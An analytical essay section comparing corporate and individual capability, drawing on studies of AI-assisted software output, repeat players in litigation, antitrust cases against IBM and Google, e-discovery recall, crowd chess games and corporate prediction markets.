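By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and about 32% had no human reviewer. So at least a fifth of all pull requests were written by AI and had no human reviewer. A developer had presumably asked for each of these changes and may have read the result. But for them, the process alone is no longer evidence that a person understood the code, as it was when one person wrote it and another approved it.

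*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." If AI writes and checks the code and nobody reads it, there is no human step left to support the strong form of the component objection. Going unread wouldn't make the code superhuman, since a lot of bad code also goes unread.

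He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The researchers also can't be sure how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use. Their main estimate, which adjusts for anything that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, not 2.

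The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories that the company had created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that Bun's pace would hold in a codebase like Google's, much of which was written before 2022. The company that He and colleagues studied had about 6.5 million lines of code, less than half of what Google's developers changed in a week in 2014.

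### From code to finished software

Reviewing is only one of the stages between writing code and giving people something they can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's benefit survives the later stages, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, were:

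| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI would appear to have made these developers seventeen times as productive if we counted lines of code, but only 30% more productive if we counted releases, the versions of a program that developers package for people to use.

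Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by treating each stage as a combination of the output of the previous stage and new human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that having much more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with only one stage, and with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

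Y = (½ · C^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished software, C is code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it. All three start at 1. If C doubles while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If C becomes 17.3 times as large, Y rises by 26%, which is the most that extra code alone can add. As with Amdahl's law, the part of the job that doesn't speed up sets the limit. If C and H both double, Y doubles.

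The number of new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores rose after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores or on SourceForge, another site for distributing software. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet.

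Their data leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which probably includes much of Google's repository. A team that writes a tool for colleagues doesn't have to attract users in an app store, so more of the benefit might remain. In October 2026, Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* relayed a report that several Google teams had used a new AI model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. These figures come from the company, and they don't measure whether the resulting products were any better.

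### Which versions of the claim survive

Compared with one person writing code by hand, Google clearly exceeds human ability in both volume and breadth. No individual could design data storage, tune compilers, and maintain an email service and a video website, all as well as Google's specialists do.

The repository also provides some evidence against the objection that combining people adds only quantity. If 25,000 equally able programmers edited the same code without tests, reviewers or owners, they would constantly break one another's work. Potvin and Levenberg say that Google needs its practices and tools to prevent this. Organisation therefore adds something that headcount does not, because it keeps the software working while people and machines change it 40,000 times a day. This is not a controlled comparison, and the tools deserve much of the credit, but it is hard to see how an unorganised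 crowd could do the same.

The case for superhuman quality is much weaker. Specialists with company-wide data can improve on what separate teams would do, as they did with Java settings, but nothing in the repository's history or the Arm migration required an idea that an excellent engineer could not have had. Google is also slower than a lone programmer at some small jobs, since even a spelling correction has to pass tests and wait for a reviewer.

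The claim about volume is weakened most if the individual has modern AI. One engineer can now supervise the production of more code in a fortnight than a large team used to write in a year, although the engineer relies on AI that a company built. But the engineer can't pay thousands of other people to decide what is worth building, check the results and take responsibility for each part. In the terms of Demirer and colleagues' model, AI can increase C for both an individual and a corporation, but only the corporation can keep increasing H by hiring.

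## Litigation capacity and legal research

Lawsuits, like codebases, take a lot of work, which a corporation can hire people to do. A company that sells the same drug throughout the United States may face hundreds of related claims at once. Its lawyers have to search its files for documents the other side has a right to see, find out how courts in each state have decided similar cases, and prepare expert witnesses in medicine and statistics. One lawyer could do all this for one small case, but not for hundreds of cases before their deadlines.

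A large company can also choose which disputes to settle, which to take to trial and which defeats to appeal. Courts follow earlier decisions on similar questions, so these choices can influence the law that applies to the company's later cases. This is a more promising example of corporate intelligence than reading a lot of documents, because it takes strategy as well as labour.

### Repeat players

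The legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided litigants into repeat players and one-shotters. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, litigate many similar cases and can plan across them. One-shotters, such as most people injured in car accidents, go to court only occasionally. Galanter offered his account as a set of conjectures. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call the article perhaps the most influential in its field.

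Some of a repeat player's advantages come from size alone and require no special intelligence. Suppose an accident victim has an even chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, but a victim who can't afford to end up with nothing might settle for $35,000. An insurer with a thousand such claims is barely affected by the outcome of any one trial. If every victim settles, the insurer pays $15 million less than it would expect to pay at trial.

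Other advantages come from experience. A repeat player knows from earlier cases what evidence it will need, so it can write its contracts and keep its records accordingly. Its lawyers get to know court officials, and its opponents learn whether it carries out its threats. It can also lobby for rules that favor it and can tell which rules will make a practical difference.

Galanter's best example of long-term planning comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers. Dealers could sue the manufacturers under a law that required good faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000. If winning set a precedent that saved $2,000 in each of the next fifty disputes, the manufacturer would recover the extra $30,000 and end up $70,000 ahead. A dealer who would never sue a manufacturer again had no reason to spend anything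 on precedent.

The manufacturers could also control which cases the courts decided, by settling those in which the dealer had the better facts and fighting the rest. Settlements normally create no precedent, so most precedents would come from cases in which the manufacturer had the better facts, and the law would develop in the manufacturers' favour.

A dealer's lawyer could easily understand every step in this strategy and still be unable to use it, because it requires control over a long series of cases. Google's codebase is similar in that people understand each change, but only an organisation can make all of them.

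A company's organisation can also lead it to make worse decisions. Galanter notes that insurance companies sometimes go to trial over large claims that they would do better to settle, because an employee who approved a big settlement would risk their career. One-shotters, who never expect to deal with the company again, sometimes have an advantage too, because they can threaten to fight at any cost and the company may believe them.

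### Win rates

If Galanter is right, repeat players should win more often. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) tested this on 5,904 decisions by 16 US state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Law students read each decision and recorded the parties and the winner. The decisions rarely showed how rich the parties were, so the researchers assumed that companies were usually stronger than individuals, and governments usually stronger than companies of similar size.

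A simple count of wins would be misleading, because these courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60% of the time. A party that had usually won in the lower court would therefore look strong on appeal, even if its lawyers were mediocre. Wheeler and colleagues corrected for this with a measure they called net advantage:

net advantage = the share of its own appeals that a party wins − the share of appeals that its opponents win against it

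Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs against stronger ones, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points for the stronger parties.

*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) applied the same measure to published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988. Individuals won 26% of their appeals, businesses 31% and the federal government 51%. The table compares the two studies, in percentage points. The state figures exclude small owner-run firms from business and small towns from government.

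| Net advantage | State supreme courts | Federal appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| Business over individuals | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| State or local government over individuals | 8.4 | 19.5 |
| State or local government over business | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Federal government over individuals | – | 34.5 |
| Federal government over business | – | 21.9 |

Businesses have a surprisingly small advantage over individuals in both studies. Governments are much more successful, including against businesses. If winning in court is a sign of superhuman intelligence, the US Justice Department is therefore a stronger example than any company.

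These figures may understate what the largest companies can do. Wheeler and colleagues report that very big companies rarely appeared in their sample. Songer and colleagues looked up fifty businesses and found that only 24 had been in a federal appeals court in the previous five years, so many were not repeat players there. The gap was wider in state decisions where it was clearer which side was stronger. Landlords had a net advantage of 19.2 points over tenants, and employers had one of 12.2 points over employees in employment disputes. Songer and Sheehan had earlier studied 1986 decisions from three federal appeals courts, including unpublished ones, and found that businesses had an advantage of nearly 20 points over individuals.

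The pattern also varies with time and place. In private disputes before the state courts, the stronger party's advantage fell from 6.3 points in the late nineteenth century to 1.8 points after 1940. In the 1960s, individuals did better than businesses in the federal appeals courts. At the US Supreme Court, *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* found no consistent benefit from greater resources. Songer and colleagues add that poor people did better there when the Court was liberal, and businesses did better when it was conservative.

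### Why the stronger side wins

A company may win in court because it was in the right, the law favours businesses, the judges sympathise with them, it paid for better lawyers or it settled its weak cases. None of these would prove that the company was more intelligent than its opponent, although choosing which cases to settle can take intelligence.

Wheeler and colleagues found that large firms had a net advantage of 16.3 points over small ones. They doubt that favourable law or sympathetic judges explain their results, because laws that protect business rarely distinguish between large and small firms, and many of the judges came from small-town legal practice. They conclude that large firms were probably better at litigation. That is plausible, but large firms may also have had better cases, for example because they could afford advice that kept them within the law.

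Songer and colleagues used a statistical model that controlled for judges' politics and whether the case was criminal. They ranked appellants from lowest to highest as individuals, businesses, state governments and the federal government. Each step up multiplied the odds of winning by 1.39, which would raise a 26% chance to about 33%. Judges' politics therefore can't explain the whole advantage, but the model could not measure how strong each side's case was.

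Brace and Hall, in *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996. They found that weaker parties' chances depended heavily on the setting, including how a state had organised its courts. The same company could therefore do well in one state and badly in another with no change in its intelligence.

Lawyers explain part of the difference. In the state courts, appellants with a law firm won 41.7% of the time against opponents with a solo lawyer, while appellants with a solo lawyer won 34.7% of the time against opponents with a firm. But when both sides had firms, the stronger party still had an advantage of 5.4 points. Songer and Bowie used federal case records and interviews with more than 60 judges, and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who independently add to their success. *Attorney Expertise, Litigant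 Success, and Judicial Decisionmaking* found that judges were more likely to rule against defendants whose lawyers did not specialise in the relevant area.

Adding *more* lawyers seems to help less. In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, Samaha and Heise found that big law firms and large legal teams did not appear to do better on appeal, other things being equal. There were signs, though, that the lead lawyer's experience mattered on the side defending the earlier decision. This fits the model of specialisation, in which a group is only as good in any one field as its best member. An appeal usually depends on a few questions of law, which one excellent lawyer can argue. A large team might help much more in a trial with thousands of witnesses and exhibits.

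Selective settlement is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Suppose a company has 100 disputes, and at trial it would win 80% of the 40 in which the facts are on its side and 30% of the other 60. If it took every dispute to trial, it would win 32 + 18 = 50. If it settled the 60 weak ones, it would win 32 of 40, so its win rate would rise from 50% to 80% even though its lawyers were no better in court.

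A company's opponents can settle too. The legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that if both sides can tell who is likely to win, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial, so only the cases that nobody can predict will reach a judge. Win rates may therefore drift towards 50% even if one side is far more capable, so a company's win rate can overstate or understate its lawyers' ability.

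### United States v. IBM

United States v. IBM is the lawsuit that best illustrates litigation capacity. According to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*, the Justice Department filed its complaint on 17 January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose business computers, and the trial opened on 19 May 1975. A memorandum by the U.S. Department of Justice (1995) describes the case as seeking "structural relief", meaning changes to the company itself, which could have included breaking it up.

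The trial took about 700 days in court. More than 950 witnesses testified, most of them outside the courtroom. Levy and Weizer report in *System Error* that the litigation produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript. At 40 pages an hour, reading the transcript once would take 2,600 hours, or 65 40-hour weeks.

The documents were a much larger burden. Time reported that the computer consultant John Diebold, whom IBM had asked to testify, had to hand over 300,000 pages from his own company and spend two months answering government lawyers' questions. He called this "a minor ripple in the ocean of paper" that IBM had delivered.

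IBM was also fighting private lawsuits, including one by a competitor, Control Data. *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a history on a personal website, reports that a Minnesota court told IBM to produce some 17 million pages in three months, though it takes the figure from another summary. Control Data's lawyers built a computerised index to search IBM's documents. When the two companies settled in January 1973, they agreed to destroy the index, which government lawyers had also hoped to use. Settling with Control Data therefore helped IBM by making the government's case against it harder.

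During the government's trial, Time's *The Case of the Century* reported that private companies had brought twenty antitrust suits against IBM since 1969 and that none had yet won, though many cases were on appeal or pending.

On 8 January 1982 the Justice Department dropped its case. William Baxter, the official in charge, called it "without merit". *AT&T and IBM* gives at least four reasons for his decision, including that he found the evidence "flimsy" and that the case was costing the government $1 million to $2 million a year.

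IBM's ability to fight for thirteen years mattered, because a company that ran out of money in the fifth year would have had to settle. But if the evidence was flimsy, a smaller company with enough money might also have won. In addition, a new administration with its own views on antitrust dropped the case. It is hard to find anything in the outcome that required superhuman intelligence.

### The search case against Google

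A similar case against Google went much faster and ended worse for the company. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, accusing Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search, partly by paying other companies to make Google their default search engine. The two sides exchanged millions of pages of documents, but the main trial in 2023 took about nine weeks. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law.

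In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Google had tried to avoid leaving damaging evidence, as Galanter would expect of a repeat player. It trained employees to be careful about what they wrote and let them decide which internal chats to preserve. Google still lost. Such policies can look like concealment in court, and Google's annoyed the judge, who declined to punish the company but warned that it might be punished next time.

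IBM and Google both faced the US government, which has its own lawyers, experts and long experience of previous cases, so neither case compares a corporation with an individual. One person could not have defended or prosecuted either company alone.

### Reading a million documents

Before an American civil trial, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. Suppose a company has to review one million documents and a lawyer can read 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The review will take

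1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000 hours

One lawyer working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to complete a 20,000-hour document review. A hundred reviewers working in parallel would need only 200 hours each, or five weeks.

Real reviews can be much slower than the fifty documents an hour assumed above. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes a review of about 1.6 million documents for Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. It took some 225 lawyers about four months and cost nearly $14 million. If the lawyers worked forty hours a week, each averaged about ten documents an hour, perhaps because some documents needed a second check for confidential legal advice. At that rate, a hundred lawyers would need nearly six months to review a million documents, and one lawyer would need fifty years.

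Reviewers can read every document and still misjudge which ones are relevant. When Roitblat and colleagues had two new teams review a sample of 5,000 documents from the Verizon case, each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked. Two people can disagree about whether an ambiguous email is relevant, so a company that hires a hundred reviewers will have them applying slightly different standards.

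### What the lawyers missed

Keyword search is quicker than reading everything, but searchers can easily overestimate how much it finds. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a system that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. It held about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages. The lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. Trained assistants ran the searches and revised them until the lawyers were satisfied.

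Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not returned, and the lawyers judged their relevance without knowing where they came from. The researchers used these judgments to estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Average recall was about 20%, although the lawyers believed they had found most of the relevant documents.

Their mistake is understandable, since about 79% of the documents they received were relevant and the searches seemed to be working. But they couldn't tell from those documents what the searches had missed. One request concerned an accident, which the people involved often called an "incident", a "situation" or a "difficulty". A lawyer who searched for "accident" would miss documents that used only those other words, and so wouldn't learn to search for them.

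Large collections make this worse. A search for one common word may return thousands of documents, so people add more words to narrow it down. If each of three words appears in 60% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, a search that requires all three will find only

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or about 22% of them. More staff could read a longer list, which would allow a broader search. But the lawyers would first have to realise that the narrow search had failed.

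Newer software learns from examples. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, the program ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones, and the lawyer checks the highest-ranked documents. The program then uses the lawyer's corrections to rank the remainder again. Because it can use many patterns at once, it may find a relevant document that doesn't contain the obvious keyword.

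In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (2011), Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted document review with review by people who read every document. On average, the software-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for the people who read everything. About 85% of the documents the software-assisted teams selected were relevant, compared with 32% for the other group. The comparison covered only five review tasks and used two of the strongest software-assisted teams, so an average company might do worse.

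Lawyers can also check recall as they go. Suppose a review of a million documents selects 20,000, of which 15,000 are relevant. The lawyers then read a random 2,000 of the 980,000 that the program rejected and find ten relevant ones, or 0.5%. That suggests about 4,900 relevant documents remain, so estimated recall is 15,000 / 19,900, or 75%. Because the sample contained only ten relevant documents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 62% to 86%, but the estimate is still much better than relying on the lawyers' confidence.

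In Grossman and Cormack's comparison, people using the software had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. If that held for a million documents, one lawyer reading 50 an hour would have to read 19,000 and could finish in under ten weeks, instead of the ten years it would take to read them all. Modern tools therefore help a lone lawyer as much as they help a lone programmer.

### Precedent and the judgement to use it

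Courts have published millions of decisions, far more than any lawyer could read, but indexes and databases let lawyers search them by subject, court or phrase. A small firm in Ohio can find the same Supreme Court decision as the legal department of a multinational company. The best databases are expensive, but their contents are mostly the work of judges. A corporation that searches them is no more entitled than the small firm to count that knowledge as its own intelligence.

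Some knowledge does belong to the corporation. The car manufacturers Galanter described could improve the same legal argument in case after case, while each dealer's lawyer usually had to start from nothing. A company can also keep information that is not in any public database, including what it paid in confidential settlements, which expert witnesses performed badly and which arguments a particular judge disliked.

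After finding a precedent, a lawyer has to judge whether to use it. Suppose a court once held a railway responsible when sparks from an engine burned a farmer's field. A lawyer whose client lost a barn to a fire started by a power line could find that decision with a search, but would then have to decide whether a power line is enough like a steam engine, whether a judge would agree, and whether to use the argument if it would weaken a better one.

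Wheeler and colleagues cite Thomas Marvell's 1978 study of one state supreme court, in which most lawyers were poor at predicting how the court would decide cases they were preparing. The judges' own assistants also struggled, even after reading both sides' written arguments. Marvell read the arguments in 109 appeals and thought the two sides were about equally good in nearly 40% of them. In the others, the side he thought better won almost three quarters of the time.

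AI now helps with some of this judgement as well as searching. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of lawyers with ChatGPT and three AI products built for legal research, using about 200 questions of American law. Graders assessed whether each answer was accurate, cited good authority and could be passed on to a client or colleague. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69%. The AI products did worse on questions that covered several jurisdictions, which are especially important to a company that operates nationwide.

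These were research questions with answers a grader could mark. They did not test questioning a hostile witness or deciding whether to accept a settlement, so a five-point lead on them does not imply a lead at running a lawsuit.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students do realistic legal tasks, randomly varying whether they worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or with Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources before answering. Both tools improved work quality on most tasks. Where they raised productivity significantly, the gains ranged from about 34% to 140%. The o1-preview model deepened the students' analysis but introduced some invented material. Students using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

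The participants were students rather than experienced lawyers, and stronger models have since replaced o1-preview. Still, the results suggest that a lone lawyer can now do some work that once needed a team of junior colleagues. A corporation can buy the same tools, but it gains less from them if it already had the junior colleagues. Both still have to check the tools' output, because lawyers are responsible for what they file. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up.

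### Intelligence or money

A billionaire who gets sued once can hire the same law firm, experts and document reviewers as a large corporation, and they will do the same amount of work for her. If their combined effort exceeds what any human could do, the law firm is the organisation mainly responsible, because the corporation and the billionaire only paid for it.

A billionaire fighting a one-off lawsuit can't buy the experience of a hundred earlier ones, and she has no future cases that would make it worthwhile to influence precedent. A corporation that remembers its past cases and plans for future ones is doing something we would call intelligent in a person. Its ability to absorb a loss that would ruin an individual isn't evidence of intelligence, because a stupid company with enough money would have it too.

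Win rates don't show how much each of these contributes. A much stronger Go player wins almost every time because both players start with an empty board, but one side in a lawsuit may start with the facts and the law so far against it that no lawyer could win. Most individuals in court also have a professional lawyer, so the contest is between two sets of experts. A six-point advantage over individuals is therefore compatible with a large difference in ability, but it could also come entirely from having better cases.

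The car manufacturers' control of precedent is better evidence of intelligence than any win rate, because we can see the plan and why it would work. A person could easily have devised the plan, but carrying it out required hundreds of disputes, enough lawyers to handle them, and the patience to lose money on some.

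## Tasks that cannot be divided

A car manufacturer could use one legal plan in hundreds of disputes and put a different lawyer on each. Some work can't be divided this way. In chess, for example, players must choose moves one after another, and colleagues can't split up even a single move because it has to suit the whole position. If corporations exceed human intelligence in general, they should beat individuals at this kind of work too.

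### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, started a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. After each of Kasparov's moves, four analysts aged 14 to 19 had 12 hours to recommend replies. His opponents, called the World Team, then had 18 hours to discuss them on a forum and vote. The move with the most votes was played, even if it received less than half of them.

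Microsoft worried that the crowd would blunder early, because the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a similar crowd in 1996. But this team organised itself. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, kept a tree of possible continuations and added suggestions and refutations from the forum, which saved people from repeating one another's analysis. Players much stronger than her began sending her their ideas. On the tenth move she found a reply that nobody had played in a recorded game, and many commentators soon thought the World was at least equal. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

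Later computer analysis proved that the game was still a draw after fifty moves if both sides played perfectly. The World lost the draw on move 54. Two of the analysts recommended one move that would have kept it, and a third recommended another. Krush recommended a move that lost by force, and the voters followed her. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

So the World Team lost because it recognised neither of the two drawing moves in front of it. The model of choosing the best idea has the same limit. If the four analysts had voted among themselves, a drawing move would have come first with two votes. Trusting Krush had worked well for forty moves, but it also meant that the team adopted her mistake.

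One game is weak evidence. Kasparov was the strongest player available, so the result shows at most that the World Team was weaker than the best individual. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, and nearly all the voters would have lost to him much faster alone. The comparison was also imperfect, because Kasparov read the World Team's forum during the game and sometimes consulted two other players, while some voters used chess programs. A company could also pay its best analysts to work full time and let them decide, rather than hold a public poll.

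Other crowds have since played champions, with mixed results. Paul mentions several in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

| Year | Individual | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Online voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | A Norwegian website's readers | Draw |
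| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Players from Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 people | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | More than 143,000 people | Draw |

The 2025 result was a surprise. According to LatestLY (2025), Chess.com, which hosted the game, had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin. The crowd was twice as large as the one that played Anand, but its size may not explain why it did better. It also faced a different champion and played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Chess programs had also long been stronger than Carlsen, so even a few influential voters who consulted one could have changed the result.

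In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*, TarjeiJS quotes Carlsen as saying that the World had played "very, very sound chess", but had perhaps not chosen the most enterprising options. That is roughly what one would expect from a vote, given the recognition limit.

### A company playing Go

Arbital's example of a Microsoft-sized company playing Go in 2010 removes some of these complications. No program could beat a top professional then, so the company would have had to rely on people. It would also have had only its own staff, whereas Kasparov's opponents could include anyone with an internet connection.

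As a rough calculation, suppose that skill at Go follows a bell curve, that a thousand of the company's employees play, and that ten million people play worldwide. By the approximation used earlier for the best of many draws, the company's strongest player would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average player, and the world's strongest about 5.3. The company would therefore lose to the champion unless its other 999 players could make up the difference of about two standard deviations.

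Yudkowsky doubts that extra people could add much to a task that cannot be divided, and he cites Kasparov's win over the World Team in support. The game is weaker support than he suggests. With help from thousands of people, the World Team probably played much better than Krush would have alone. But some of that help came from grandmasters, and nobody knows whether the team played better than the strongest of them would have alone.

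If the company hired the champion, his new colleagues might still help him prepare for the game. They could work in parallel, dividing up the opponent's past games, looking for weaknesses and testing possible openings. Once the game began, however, he would have to choose each move himself or let weaker players influence him.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Yudkowsky thinks a corporation's overall strategy is more like playing Go than designing an aircraft. His argument relies on two standards, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines relative to an observer and a subject area.

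An agent has epistemic efficiency if the observer can't predictably improve on its estimates. It doesn't have to be right. If a bus company's predicted arrival times are often wrong by five minutes, but passengers can't tell whether the next bus will be early or late, the predictions are efficient relative to the passengers. If the passengers know that buses always run late on Mondays, the predictions are not. In symbols, an estimate P of some quantity Y is efficient relative to someone who knows H if

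E(Y − P | H) = 0

which means that nothing this person knows would tell them in which direction the estimate is likely to be wrong.

An agent has instrumental efficiency if the observer can't see a better strategy for its goals. If U(s) is how well a strategy s is expected to serve the agent's own goals, the agent's choice s* must satisfy

U(s*) ≥ U(s) for every strategy s that the observer can think of

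A modern chess program meets this standard relative to a human grandmaster. If the program makes a move that looks bad, the grandmaster should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

Yudkowsky argues that corporations have neither kind of efficiency. He accepts that the share prices of large corporations are efficient, because anyone who could predict an error in the price could make money by trading on it until the error disappeared. But the price is investors' estimate, and it often falls sharply after the company does something foolish. He also knows of no way to combine people's judgement about strategy as effectively as markets combine their forecasts.

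A commenter under AI Impacts' article on group intelligence also argues that corporations are not superintelligences, and gives another example. A company's shares often rise as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or gives up some other mistake. Many investors may have known about the mistake for years, but it persisted because they had no way to profit by correcting it. The commenter adds that if corporations were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear power plant any human could imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

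A commenter replying under the article agrees that no existing corporation is efficient compared with the best other human institutions, such as markets, which combine the knowledge of far more people. But the commenter argues that efficiency is relative, so an institution could still become efficient relative to a particular person or group, such as the people who set it up and hope to control it.

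This reply is right about the definition, which matters a great deal when comparing corporations with individuals. An agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity on every subject would almost certainly be superintelligent, but no corporation or individual human comes close to that. Einstein made mistakes that other physicists corrected, and those physicists were not all more intelligent than he was.

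The two standards are far apart in the model of choosing the best idea. Suppose a company adopts the best of a thousand employees' ideas, which scores about 165 if the ideas are independent and the judges perfect. Only about one person in 1,700 would beat that with a single idea. But if a million outsiders also think about the company's problem, about 600 of them will have a better idea, and the best will score about 197. The company is therefore a better strategist than almost everyone but still falls far short of instrumental efficiency.

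The company also could not easily find those 600 people, since many of the other 999,400 might feel equally sure. Spotting one error after reading about it in a newspaper is much easier than running the company, which means making thousands of decisions without knowing which will turn out to be mistakes. A fair test of a critic would be to have her write down her advice on every decision in advance, and then count how often she did better than the company.

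### Betting on the company's future

Forecasting comes closest to such a test, because people record their estimates before they know the answer. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three companies in which employees could bet on business questions. A typical security pays 1 if a project finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't, so a price of 0.70 serves as an estimate of a 70% chance of finishing on time. The prizes were small. Google gave away $10,000 a quarter by raffle, Ford offered a few gift certificates, and the conglomerate Koch Industries only publicised its best traders.

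Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the market prices with forecasts by company experts. They used the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. The last column below shows the change in a typical error, calculated by taking the square root.

| Company | Expert forecast | Market's squared error ÷ expert's | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
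| Google | Demand for its products | 0.727 | 15% |
| Ford | Weekly vehicle sales | 0.742 | 14% |
| Koch | Economic figures, in three or more ranges | 0.924 | 4% |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | 0.908 | 5% |

The market did better in all four comparisons. The Ford comparison is the most interesting because Ford uses its expert's forecasts to plan production and has good reason to get them right. But it rests on only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, the experts had only set the ranges or thresholds for employees to bet on. The experts may have put less effort into this than into a formal forecast, and employees could see those ranges and thresholds before betting.

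These results partly support Yudkowsky, because the companies' experts were not epistemically efficient relative to their own colleagues. They also count against him, because those colleagues work for the company too, and a company that listened to them would have better estimates than its chosen expert could provide. The gain is in quality, since the market answered the same questions more accurately. Yudkowsky makes an exception for the very few companies that run well-funded internal markets with many participants.

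The markets' prices were also wrong in predictable ways. At Google, prices for finishing a project on schedule were about 24 percentage points too high, after adjusting for other biases. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. Prices for good outcomes also rose by three or four points after a day on which Google's shares gained 2%, although the share price had little to do with whether a given project would be late. Anyone who knew about these biases could have improved on the market's estimates. More experienced traders did, and earned higher returns. By the end of the period in 2007, Cowgill and Zitzewitz could no longer detect the biases.

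### Why companies ignore what they know

Few companies rely on their employees' bets, which is odd if the bets are so useful. One Google executive did act on them. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager for a new project, and employees betting on the next quarter gave it little chance of succeeding. The executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" and changed the plans for the team, and Google made the hire that quarter.

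Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that at four companies, senior managers closed or limited a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. This may have been reasonable. The managers may have already known about the trouble and not wanted to discourage everyone else, or they may have worried about giving employees inside information that affected the share price. But a manager whose project is failing also has a personal reason not to want its chances measured.

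Schwarz describes a similar problem in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. He started Google's second internal prediction market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. He offered it to the managers who forecast how much computing equipment Google's data centres would need, where a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate. They still declined, because their bosses judged them on whether other teams could follow, adjust and rely on the process, and they stood to gain little from better accuracy.

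Schwarz also recalls that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised Google's top executives much more than it surprised employees who worked on similar systems. His market had been running a forecasting contest on language models for six months, but its questions were about Google's own progress, and the executives needed forecasts about competitors. He blames himself for this mismatch. Some people at the company understood what was coming, but its decisions did not reflect what they knew, as also happened in Stasser and Titus's four-student groups.

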